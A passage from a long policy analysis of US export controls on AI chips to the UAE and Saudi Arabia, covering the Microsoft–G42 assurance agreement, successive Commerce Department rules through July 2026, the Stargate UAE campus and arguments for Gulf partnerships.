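| US law | G42 must comply with US rules as they change | Microsoft |
| Penalties | Microsoft may impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London | Microsoft |
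| Security and data protection | Both companies must meet or exceed US standards | Microsoft |
| Model weights | Microsoft was still working out how to protect them in May 2024 | Microsoft |
| Transfer of chips and models | The agreement does not authorise it | US official (Raimondo) |

The clause on Chinese equipment made a public promise contractually binding, and it seems to go further than the promise did. In December 2023 Xiao spoke of phasing out purchases, which could have left existing Huawei machines running for years. The contract reportedly requires G42 to stop using Huawei's telecoms equipment. No public account gives a deadline or specifies what "Chinese gear" covers, such as whether it includes cameras or power supplies.

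The clause also applies only to G42. The UAE's telecoms networks run on Huawei hardware, so data sent between a G42 site and its customers may still pass through Huawei equipment. Encryption can hide the contents of the data, but the operator of the equipment can see its destination and volume.

The limits on surveillance and on sharing with governments are harder to interpret. G42 has a surveillance business. If the Abu Dhabi police asked it for a system that searches camera footage for a particular face, whether G42 could build it with Microsoft's tools would depend on the contract's definition of surveillance, which is secret. The reported wording on sharing covers "other governments or militaries," which may mean governments other than the UAE's. If so, G42 could share the technology with its own government without permission. It is also unclear whether permission has to come from Microsoft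 or from the US government.

The duty to check customers comes from banking, where a "know your customer" rule requires a bank to find out who is behind an account before opening it. US regulators had proposed a similar rule for cloud companies but had not adopted it by May 2024, so the contract required more on this point than the law did.

As Microsoft executives described it, the ban on Chinese firms covers training a model but not running one. A Chinese company might therefore be allowed to use G42's services to run a finished model for its own customers, unless an unpublished clause forbids it.

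The protection of model weights was the least settled part of the agreement. A data centre can encrypt weights in storage, but Smith said in May 2024 that nobody could yet keep them encrypted while a model was running. He thought promising methods were at least a year away. Until then, someone with the right access to a machine running the model might be able to copy the weights.

Microsoft was therefore considering what Smith called a "vault within a vault," a separate, restricted area of the data centre for the chips and weights. Microsoft would also keep legal ownership of its technology, even inside a building that G42 owned. This would help Microsoft in court after a theft but do little to prevent one.

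Smith said Washington wanted "a trusted US company" to guard the technology. A month before the deal, a US government review board had sharply criticised Microsoft's own security over a breach in which Chinese hackers obtained senior officials' data.

### Who can enforce it

Despite its name, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement is a contract between Microsoft and G42. Raimondo said that officials had received extensive briefings and were comfortable with it, but the United States and the UAE did not sign their own accord alongside it. Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so the US government can't take G42 to arbitration for breaking a promise to Microsoft unless the unpublished text gives it that right.

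Microsoft's own powers look strong. In arbitration, private judges settle a dispute under rules the parties chose in advance, and most countries have signed a treaty that obliges their courts to enforce the result. Microsoft told Nellis that it could therefore seize G42's assets in many countries without going through the Emirati legal system. This protection is important because G42's chairman is the Emirati president's brother, but the size of the penalties is not public.

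Microsoft also has reasons not to use those powers. It owns part of G42 and sells it cloud services, so if it penalised G42 heavily, its stake would lose value and it might lose a customer. But Microsoft needs Commerce Department licences to ship advanced chips to the UAE, and officials could refuse the next licence if they discovered that it had hidden a breach. Fear of losing licences would probably lead Microsoft to use its powers if chips went missing, but might not if G42 had merely been careless in checking a customer.

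The agreement also requires each company to give security assurances to its home government. Microsoft answers to US officials who can refuse it a licence, while the UAE's national security adviser is also G42's chairman.

Washington's approval was also loose. Smith called the provisions "informal" and said that with Raimondo "one knows pretty clearly whether she approves or rejects something." That may have worked while she was commerce secretary, but she left office nine months after the deal. The text is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies have changed it since.

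### Congress's questions

Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in May 2024 that the executive branch had not fully briefed Congress on the deal. On 10 July he and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor as chairman of the select committee on China, wrote to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser.

In the letter, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) published, they asked for a formal intelligence assessment of G42's links to the Chinese Communist Party, the Chinese military and the rest of the Chinese state. They wanted it to cover the risk of chips, research or engineering know-how reaching China through the partnership. They asked to see the results before G42 received any technology, services or research.

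The chairmen were most worried about the deal's second phase, which they said would need "significantly more robust" safeguards than the first. Microsoft had agreed to restrict what it transferred to G42 in the first phase, but it was already negotiating the second, which would involve exporting sensitive technology. The chairmen also pointed out that the UAE's president had recently been in Beijing, where he reportedly discussed cooperation on AI. *US lawmakers raise worries about China in Microsoft deal* (Alper and Bing, 2024) reports that a committee aide said Microsoft was expected to export both restricted chips and model weights.

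In a brief public reply, Microsoft spokesman David Cuddy told Bloomberg (2024) that the company was working closely with the National Security Council and the Commerce Department, and that US national security would remain "a principal priority." He did not address the Chinese links or the safeguards for the second phase. The White House said it was in regular dialogue with members of Congress.

Microsoft had given fuller answers two months earlier, when its executives described the customer checks and the London arbitration and said they would welcome a debate about new laws on transferring AI technology. In November 2025 Smith wrote that Microsoft had consulted members and staff from both parties in both houses of Congress while drafting the assurance agreement, and had changed the text in response. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* also credits US lawmakers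 with direct input.

This seems hard to reconcile with the July letter, in which McCaul and Moolenaar objected to a transfer of technology "without Congressional consultation." Both accounts could be true, since the chairmen also mentioned "numerous productive conversations" with Microsoft and complained mainly about the administration. But discussing a private contract with selected members is not the same as submitting it to Congress for oversight. Without the text, outsiders cannot check which suggestions Microsoft accepted.

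The government approved Microsoft's first chip exports under the partnership about two months after the letter. Intelligence assessments are usually classified, so it is not clear whether officials waited for the one the chairmen had requested.

### Chips and model weights in the UAE

When the companies announced the deal, Raimondo said it did not authorise any transfer of AI models or chips. In May 2024 Smith said that a second phase could involve transfers of both chips and models, including model weights, but that it had no firm timetable and would need Commerce Department approval. At the time, the US government could stop Microsoft from shipping servers to Abu Dhabi, but no US regulation restricted the export of AI models or their weights.

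In September 2024 the Commerce Department approved chip exports to a site in the UAE that Microsoft operates, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), which relied on unnamed people familiar with the licence. They said Microsoft had to keep out staff from countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and anyone on the Entity List. The restrictions applied to people physically in China, the Chinese government and anyone working for an organisation headquartered there. The licence also banned using the site to train models for people from the embargoed countries.

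Some of these conditions resemble clauses in the assurance agreement, but the US government can enforce a licence. If Microsoft breaks a condition, the Bureau of Industry and Security can fine it or withdraw the licence. The government does not have to persuade Microsoft to act against a business partner, and most of Microsoft's staff and property are in the United States. This is a good reason to send chips to a site that Microsoft runs before sending any to G42.

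Smith wrote in 2025 that licences granted under the Biden administration had allowed Microsoft to build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE. Microsoft uses the A100, which dates from 2020, as a unit of computing power. The actual hardware was a mix of A100s and the newer H100s and H200s.

In September 2025, the Trump administration approved more chips, equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. These were GB300s, which are much more powerful, so the number of physical chips would be far smaller. Smith said the new licences came with "updated and stringent" safeguards but did not describe them. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* reports that the new chips would nearly triple Microsoft's computing power in the country. By Smith's figures, they would nearly quadruple it, because the added capacity alone is almost three times the existing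 capacity.

Together the licences cover the equivalent of 81,900 A100s, which matches the Abu Dhabi Media Office's figure of more than 80,000. An H100 is roughly three times as fast as an A100, so they equal about 26,000 H100s. That is plenty to serve customers in a country of about 11 million people, but far less than the largest American clusters, which contain hundreds of thousands of chips. Microsoft called its approval a first step towards wider Emirati access, and G42 later obtained its own licences.

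Model weights, as well as chips, may be in the UAE. Smith wrote that Microsoft was using its chips there to "provide access to" models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft itself and open-source developers. If the models run on those chips, copies of their weights must be on machines in the UAE. But the phrase could also describe an application that runs in Abu Dhabi and sends queries to a model hosted elsewhere. Smith listed cybersecurity and physical security among the subjects of the assurance agreement but did not say whether Microsoft had built the vault he described in 2024.

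### What Microsoft is spending

In November 2025 Smith broke down the $15.2 billion that Microsoft has committed to the UAE as follows.

| | 2023–2025 | 2026–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in G42 | $1.5 billion | None listed |
| Building and equipping data centres | More than $4.6 billion | More than $5.5 billion |
| Local operating costs and cost of goods sold | More than $1.2 billion | Almost $2.4 billion |
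| Total | Just over $7.3 billion | More than $7.9 billion |

Smith told Reuters that data centres were by far the biggest part of the investment, according to ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE*. They account for about two-thirds of the total. Planned spending on them works out at roughly $1.4 billion a year from 2026 to 2029, slightly less than the average for the previous three years.

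In September 2026, Microsoft said it would invest more than $10 billion by 2030 in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft adds $2B to its Gulf spending through 2030*, notes that $7.9 billion of this is money Microsoft had already promised the UAE. The other $2 billion or so includes $400 million for undersea cables and related infrastructure. Warner (2026), in *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*, describes the overall plan as accelerating investment.

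Even a modest increase was notable, because Iran had been at war since February and data centres had become targets. Drones had struck two Amazon sites in the UAE, and Amazon said in September that it could not recover some data from its damaged facilities there and in Bahrain. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft was keeping all its pre-war investment plans and adding to them, according to Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026). He declined to break down the total by country or project, partly for security reasons.

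Microsoft also gave no update on one of its main projects with G42. The two companies had planned to add 200 megawatts of data centre capacity in the UAE by 2026 through Khazna, a data centre company that G42 owns, according to Nukta.

Microsoft is also working with Humain and with Qai, Qatar's national AI company, but Smith said it did not plan to invest capital in either.

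## What Washington has asked in return for chips

Microsoft could send advanced chips to Abu Dhabi because it runs the site that holds them. G42 and Humain wanted to own such chips themselves, and the US government changed its terms for allowing this five times between October 2023 and July 2026. At first it asked Gulf buyers mainly for security measures. Since May 2025 it has also asked for investment in the United States, and it now wants two Emirati firms to become US companies.

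### Licences, inspections and caps, 2023–2025

In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement on chip sales to China to cover sales to most of the Middle East, because Chinese companies could otherwise buy chips through third countries. The rule covered nearly all of Group D:4, the BIS category for countries that raise concerns about missile technology, which included the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

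The main threshold was a processing-power score of 4,800. Even Nvidia's old A100 scores 4,992, so almost any chip a company would choose for a new AI data centre needed a licence. The rule did not limit the number of chips. Reviewers were supposed to lean towards approval if the buyer had no Chinese parent, but they decided each application separately, and big orders took longer. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that officials were holding up large sales to the region while they worked out a policy. Microsoft received a licence in September 2024.

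That same month BIS opened its Validated End User programme to data centre operators, so that approved operators would not have to apply for a licence for every shipment. The programme had long let screened buyers in China and India receive certain goods on the same basis. An operator had to disclose its owners and customers, describe its physical and computer security, report to BIS regularly and let US officials inspect the site. BIS replaced the scheme less than four months later, without having announced an approval for any Gulf data centre.

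The replacement was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week in office. It was the first regime to put numbers on what the Gulf could have. Eighteen close allies faced no ceiling. The Gulf states were in a large middle group with countries such as Switzerland and Poland, and the terms for that group depended on the buyer:

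- Ordinary buyers in each country shared an allowance of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, for the three years to the end of 2027. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double it.
- A Gulf company that met strict security standards could apply for a special status and build up to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2027.
- A US cloud company with a similar status could build in any country in the group, but it could keep no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one of them and had to keep at least half in the United States.

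The diffusion rule also contained the first US export controls on model weights, covering the most powerful models whose developers had not published them.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and insult dozens of friendly countries by placing them in a second tier. BIS promised a replacement, but according to Morgan Lewis, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned one.

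BIS never formally removed the diffusion rule from its regulations. They still require a licence to send the most powerful chips anywhere in the world, but BIS declines to enforce this for most countries. In practice, the withdrawal returned the Gulf to the 2023 arrangement, in which each buyer needed a licence and no published rule set how many chips it could expect. That number now depended on what each government could negotiate.

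### The May 2025 framework

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, the day companies would have had to start complying with the diffusion rule. G42 was to build the campus on 10 square miles and operate it with US partners. The US Department of Commerce's press release, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), reserves the computing power for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers." Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft. The release does not identify who would approve the other providers.

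The campus came with a wider agreement between the two governments, described in the UAE Embassy's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025). The UAE promised to prevent diversion and to work with Washington on stricter checks of who uses the computers. The White House said the UAE had also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to "invest in, build, or finance" US data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, according to *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

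Reuters has since reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for chips (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The official statements from May 2025 cover diversion and regulation but include no commitment to cut those ties. The UAE may have promised more in private, but outsiders could not hold it to a promise that neither government has published.

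The investment promise is easier to measure, though it has gaps. If the Abu Dhabi campus reaches its full size, the UAE will owe 5 gigawatts of data centres in the United States. The White House gave no timetable, and neither government has explained how it counts capacity towards that total. The White House's wording seems broad enough to include buying existing data centres. MGX and its partners agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, which had about 5 gigawatts running or planned. If Washington counted all of it, the UAE could meet most of its obligation without adding much to what Aligned would have built anyway.

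Reuters' sources said that the UAE could be allowed to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025, but the White House and the Commerce Department gave no figure. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* puts G42's share at 20%, or 100,000 chips a year, with the rest going to US companies operating in the country. EnterpriseAM reports that the arrangement was to run until 2027.

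On those figures, G42 could have bought 300,000 chips in three years. That is close to the 320,000 that the diffusion rule would have allowed a Gulf company with special status, but that limit was counted in H100s, and the newer chips are at least twice as fast. The bigger change was that G42's access under the framework depended on an agreement between governments, in which investment counted as well as security. The diffusion rule would have required it to pass a published security test.

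For months G42 received no chips under the agreement. The first licences, in October 2025, went to other data centre projects with US links. They included no chips for G42, The National (2025) reported, citing Bloomberg, and it was unclear when more licences would follow. G42 was already building by then. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) noted that construction was advancing while the US export rules for the data centre's chips were still undefined.

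### The November 2025 approvals

G42 and Humain got their approvals in November 2025, in the week that the Saudi crown prince visited Washington. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced chip. The limit is on total computing power, so a company that chose slower chips could presumably buy more of them.

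The 35,000 GB300s approved for G42 were about a third of the share it had reportedly been promised for a single year. A GB300 has roughly the computing power of two and a half H100s, so the approval still came to about 88,000 H100s, more than three times what Microsoft had permission to install in the UAE at the time.

The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements," which the department did not describe. It said that BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance continuously. The wording suggests that some details were still open on the day of the announcement. Hawkins's *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* reports that people familiar with the decision declined to elaborate on the conditions.

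The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) supports the sales, arguing that the United States must build more computing capacity with Gulf partners to stay ahead of China. But it also urges the Commerce Department to publish the security requirements as part of a clear plan for exports to the region. Publishing them would help other buyers prepare and let outsiders judge whether they are "rigorous". There is a case for withholding details that would help people get round the security measures, but it does not cover basic terms, such as whether Chinese companies may rent the chips.

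### The rule of July 2026

The next change ended the need for licences for a short list of buyers. BIS issued the rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, without a public comment period. It took effect on 10 July 2026 and appeared in the Federal Register four days later.

BIS enforces the chip licence requirement for countries in Group D:4 but not for those in Group A:5. Moving the UAE from D:4 to A:5 would have let every company there buy advanced chips without a licence, so BIS kept the requirement for the UAE. For the most powerful chips, it relies on the worldwide licence requirement that the diffusion rule left in the regulations. This is the administration's main chip control on the UAE, though it refuses to enforce the same requirement against most other countries.

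BIS then exempted the approved entities and gave most of them access to Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a licence exception for other sensitive goods, including some military equipment. In a data centre, it would cover things like thermal imaging cameras for the perimeter.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | STA for other goods? | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
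| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI, and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
| All other companies | No | No | Not applicable |

The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors, so Mubadala would still need a licence. Anthropic is not on the list of US companies, so it would also need one if it wanted its own chips in the country. A Chinese company's branch in Dubai needs a licence too, and BIS would be very unlikely to grant it.

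The approval for the Emirati armed forces to buy chips has no expiry date and no limit on quantity. Microsoft's agreement with G42 leaves unclear whether G42 may share Microsoft's technology with the military, but this matters less now that the military can buy the chips itself.

For a shipment to qualify, both the company that receives the chips and every "end user" must be on the list of approved entities. BIS defines an end user as the party abroad that receives and ultimately uses the item. A customer who rents computing time over a network receives no hardware, so a company that rents G42's chips this way probably doesn't have to be on the list. Approval does not override other US rules, including those on military and weapons uses and on companies on the Entity List.

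The rule does not limit how many chips an approved entity can buy. BIS describes the licence-free access as consistent with the May 2025 framework, so the reported annual quota may still exist as an understanding between the governments, but the regulation does not include it.

The rule also does not tie the chips to a particular site. The address column for G42 and Core42 is blank, and a note allows listed companies to receive goods at any of their UAE addresses. The note refers to goods sent under STA, for which neither firm has approval, so BIS may have worded it carelessly. The 2024 licence for Microsoft, by comparison, covered a particular site.

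#### How a company gets onto the list

A company that wants approval writes to BIS for an advisory opinion. The secretary of commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and BIS must tell the company within another five days. The decision can cover chips, STA or both.

For STA, BIS says it will weigh US national security and foreign policy interests, including how well the applicant can comply with the rules and whether it has done so before. The rule gives no separate criteria for applicants who want only chips, though BIS would presumably consider much the same factors.

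Unusually, the new procedure does not mention the Defense and Energy departments, which normally review export licence applications alongside Commerce and State and can escalate decisions they disagree with. The national security adviser could bring in their views, but a company can join the list of approved buyers without the Pentagon's formal agreement, and can then keep buying chips without further review of individual orders.

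#### The deadline for G42 and Core42

The deadline is 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. BIS says in the explanatory part of the rule that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply through the 30-day procedure to keep their status.

Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define "US company". The term could mean a company headquartered in the United States, which is the test BIS uses for Amazon and the others. It could also mean a company incorporated there or one owned by Americans. G42 could meet the first two definitions while Sheikh Tahnoon kept control. Talks about American ownership of G42 have been under way, but the rule does not require Americans to own any particular share.

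The binding text is also stricter than the explanation. It does not mention becoming a US company, and it ends both approvals automatically on 6 April unless BIS gives notice. G42 could therefore become a US company and still lose its status if BIS did nothing. That gives the Commerce Department some leverage until April, but only over future purchases, because the rule has no provision for recovering chips G42 already holds.

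#### What MGX gets

BIS "intends to favorably review" licence applications that involve MGX for chips and servers going to the UAE. This statement is in the explanation accompanying the regulation, not in the regulation itself, and Steptoe notes that MGX is not an approved entity. Each shipment still needs a licence, so BIS can attach conditions to it. MGX and G42 have the same chairman, but MGX is formally under closer supervision.

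MGX's position is also odd because it is an investment firm with no obvious need for servers of its own, so the promise probably concerns data centres it helps to finance. The promise covers applications "involving" MGX, which could include those from partners that would otherwise get no special treatment.

#### No monitoring duty in the rule

The November 2025 approvals came with reporting requirements and a promise of continuous monitoring. The July rule contains neither for chips that approved entities receive without a licence. It does not require G42 to count its chips, report where they are, identify its customers or admit inspectors.

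STA requires exporters and recipients to exchange written assurances and keep records. But G42 and Core42, the two Emirati companies on the list, do not have STA, and the chips are not exported under it. The part of the rule with the most detailed conditions therefore does not cover the companies that prompted most of the concern about China.

There is still some oversight. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, and exporters generally have to keep records of their shipments for five years. Exporters break the law if they keep supplying a buyer they know is diverting chips, and "knowing" includes being aware that diversion is very likely. Chips that G42 bought under the November licence should also remain subject to that licence's conditions. G42 runs its own monitoring system, which it built to meet earlier US demands, and Morgan Lewis expects such systems to shape what US officials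 want from other companies in the region.

The two governments may also have privately agreed on monitoring, but a breach of that agreement would not automatically breach US export regulations. When chips are exported under a licence, BIS can penalise a company for breaking a written condition. When no licence is needed, BIS can remove a company from the list or prosecute diversion, but a company that only stopped reporting would not have violated the rule.

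BIS expects the rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year across all types of goods. That is a small reduction in paperwork, but one application can cover tens of thousands of chips, and each gave US officials a chance to ask questions.

#### A side effect for investors

The rule may also affect Emirati investment in the United States. Some foreign investors must notify CFIUS before buying into a company whose technology they would need a licence to receive. According to Morgan Lewis, an investor eligible for STA can be exempt from notifying in some cases. For now the exemption seems limited to the UAE government, since state-owned companies are excluded and G42 and Core42 lack STA. If BIS granted STA to an Emirati fund, it would also relax the investment rules for that fund, without any decision by CFIUS. CFIUS could still open a review on its own initiative.

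### Saudi Arabia still needs licences

None of this applies to Saudi Arabia, which remains in Group D:4. Humain needs a licence for its advanced chips, whether they come from Nvidia or a competitor.

Humain's best-known assurance about China is a public statement by its chief executive, Tareq Amin, that the company will not buy equipment from Huawei. This promise is narrower than the one G42 gave Microsoft. It covers new purchases, and Humain, founded in 2025, had little old equipment to remove. Humain has also published no contract that lets an American partner audit it or impose penalties. The November 2025 licence may include stronger commitments, but its conditions are secret.

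The promise also does not bind Humain's owners. Fortune (2025) noted that Aramco, which now has 49% of Humain, had spoken publicly about using models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Running a Chinese model on American chips does not in itself send anything to China, because anyone can download the weights and use them offline. But it shows that the companies around Humain have not made the choice between Washington and Beijing that US officials demanded of G42. Huawei has also run a cloud region in Riyadh since 2023.

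In November 2025, Humain announced a three-year plan for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia and the United States, about 17 times the number the Commerce Department approved for the company that month. *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (Mercer, 2026) describes a smaller step. Humain would add about 6,000 Blackwell chips, starting in the last quarter of 2026, and then about 21,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips in the summer of 2027. An unnamed US customer would get 50 of the 84 megawatts.

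It is unclear whether the existing approval covers these chips. The Vera Rubin generation is much faster than the GB300, and if each chip counted as even two GB300s, 21,000 of them would exceed the 35,000 limit on their own. Humain or its American customer would then need another licence. *From launch to IPO* (Arab News, 2026) reports that Humain is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and buyers will have to guess how many chips Washington will allow.

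The stricter regime has not stopped Humain from starting operations. Its cloud service already runs on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, and the Saudi commerce ministry is among its first customers. Humain says more than 90% of the capacity is in use, Middle East AI News reports. Chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, went into service at the end of August 2026, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). These installations are fairly small, but Humain had licensed chips working for customers while the much larger Abu Dhabi campus, which has more generous rules, had yet to open.

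Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if the United States gives other Gulf countries similar treatment. Saudi Arabia would be the obvious candidate, but BIS has not announced any such change.

### What has reached the Abu Dhabi campus

The first part of the campus is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, which G42's data centre company, Khazna, is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them, according to *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the AI research organisation Epoch AI's directory of large data centres. This arrangement would only loosely fit the promise to reserve the campus for American cloud companies and approved providers, because an Emirati company would own the chips and an American one would be their main user.

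Al Otaiba (2026), the UAE's ambassador in Washington, announced on 8 May that the UAE had received its first batch of chips and that more were on the way (*Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*). The South China Morning Post identifies them as Blackwell Ultra chips, the generation that includes the GB300. Neither source gives the number of chips. The delivery came almost six months after the Commerce Department's approval and a year after the framework. The joint working group that oversees the partnership had first met only in March.

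The opening date has slipped. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, said the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (The National, 2025). Al Otaiba said in May that they would come online "very soon." On 26 October, after that quarter had ended, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (EconoTimes, 2026) still described them as expected in 2026. Officials have also given different sizes for the first phase, from 200 to 500 megawatts.

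The public evidence had changed little by early December. Epoch AI updated its entry on 18 November and still listed the site as under construction, with no capacity running. However, the newest satellite image in the entry is a year old, which weakens that evidence. The image shows two partly built halls and no clear sign of work on others. Epoch AI projected that both halls would be operating by 1 December 2026, based partly on a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, that was more than a year late. Neither G42 nor OpenAI appears to have announced an opening. Chips may be running in one of the halls for testing, but no public evidence confirms it.

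Epoch AI estimates that the first phase will hold the equivalent of about 253,000 H100s if it opens at the planned scale. The chips approved for G42 in November 2025 would fill roughly a third of that. Since July, G42 has been able to buy the rest without a licence. That makes the April deadline more pressing, because the company has two large halls to fill and eight more to build.

The remaining 4 gigawatts or so may never be built on one site. In April 2026, a month after the attacks on Amazon's sites, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the plan, according to The Straits Times. Four of them expected the later phases to become a network of data centres across the country, with some parts underground and the most sensitive, such as those with military data, possibly inside mountains. The first phase would go ahead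 on its current site, with extra protection against air attack. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details.

Spreading the campus out would make it harder to destroy but also harder to inspect. The 2025 framework described a single campus, where a small team could in principle count the servers and check the visitor logs. A dozen sites would need more inspectors and more secure transport between buildings, and some would be military facilities that the UAE has good reason to keep foreigners out of.

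## Three views of Gulf money and US chips

People who argue about these deals mostly agree on what the companies and governments have announced. They disagree about what the Gulf states would do if Washington turned them down, and about how much control the United States keeps over its chips once they are abroad. They fall roughly into three camps, which favour partnership, restriction or strict conditions.

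The camps don't follow party lines. Republicans led the early scrutiny of G42, and Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* describes a reported split inside the Trump administration between China hawks and officials closer to the technology industry.

### The case for partnership

The Trump administration, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Gulf governments support the deals for different reasons. Put together, their argument runs like this:

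1. US AI companies need more capital and electricity than they can easily find at home, and the Gulf has both.
2. The Gulf states will build data centres anyway. If they can't buy American chips, they will buy Huawei's.
3. A country that builds on American technology comes to depend on it, which gives Washington influence over how the country uses it.
4. Selling to a friendly government on agreed terms therefore protects American interests better than refusing to sell.

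The need for capital is clearest in data centres. *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain, 2026), a paper for the New Lines Institute think tank, cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that they could require $6.7 trillion of investment worldwide by 2030. Hussain doubts that American technology companies can fund their share alone and wants Washington to ease its chip limits on the UAE, partly so that Emirati money keeps coming. The Emirati investor MGX, for example, planned to put about $7 billion into the US Stargate venture. Dario Amodei made a similar case for Gulf capital at Anthropic in 2025.

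The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the official version of the argument in the Federal Register when it upgraded the UAE in July 2026. It cited decades of joint work against Iran, Emirati help during that year's war, and Emirati investment in the United States "valued at over $1 trillion." BIS did not say how much of that sum the UAE had already spent. The two countries agreed on a ten-year, $1.4 trillion investment framework in March 2025, so the figure may include money pledged but not yet spent.

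As White House AI adviser, David Sacks said in May 2025 that the chip sales would "cement American technology as the global standard." He also stressed that American cloud companies would own and run most of the computers in the UAE, and that the Emiratis would pay for matching data centres in the United States. Microsoft argues that an American company operating locally can guard the technology, as Microsoft does at the site it runs in the UAE.

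Nvidia's argument is more commercial. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift* reports that Nvidia earned $17 billion in China and more than $61 billion in the United States in the year before the May 2025 deals, and attributes the gap largely to export controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the lost revenue could have paid for American jobs and research. The company also argued that controls encourage China to develop better products and sell them around the world.

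Supporters see chip exports as a security measure as well as a trade because they believe the exports make Gulf operators dependent on the United States. An operator that has designed its data halls around Nvidia's machines and trained its staff on Nvidia's software would find it slow and expensive to switch. It also needs new chips every few years, which Washington can withhold. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute describes the policy as "Compute Diplomacy."

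However, the United States could also become dependent on the Gulf. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, points out that the country is struggling to supply enough power for its own AI data centres. If American companies came to rely on Gulf energy to train their models, the Saudis and Emiratis could gain "immense long-term leverage."

#### What the Gulf governments want

The UAE argues that it has already sided with the United States over China and made sacrifices to do so. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the UAE company G42 removed Huawei equipment, sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies and agreed to check its business partners against US restricted lists (Chavez, 2025). In February 2026, G42 announced a system for tracking the use of its computing clusters. Jacob Helberg, the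 US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" about who uses the clusters (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*).

In return, the UAE wants a reliable supply of chips. A large data centre takes years to plan and costs billions, so frequent changes in US export terms are expensive for the buyer. The Emirati side saw the July 2026 rule as overdue recognition. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, said it affirmed decades of "deep and dependable" cooperation, according to Aletihad's *UAE welcomes US decision to ease export controls* (2026).

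It is unclear which of G42's concessions were binding. Chavez classes its removal of Huawei equipment and sale of Chinese investments as voluntary steps beyond its assurance agreement with Microsoft, but press reports in 2024 described the Huawei removal as a term of the agreement. If Chavez is right, G42 could return to Huawei equipment without breaking the agreement, though it would probably lose access to American chips.

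Saudi Arabia has offered less. One state-backed AI fund has said it would divest from Chinese technology if Washington asked, according to The Exchange Asia's *Huawei Pursues AI Chip Exports to Middle East and Asia*. But the Saudi government has worked with Huawei on AI for years.

### Could Huawei fill the gap?

The easiest claim in the partnership case to test is that the Gulf would turn to Huawei, because Huawei has tried to sell AI chips there. In 2025 it offered a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips to prospective buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia. One was the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, Cerebras's main customer. MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei Seeks to Export Ascend 910B AI Chips to Middle East* reports limited interest and no completed deals.

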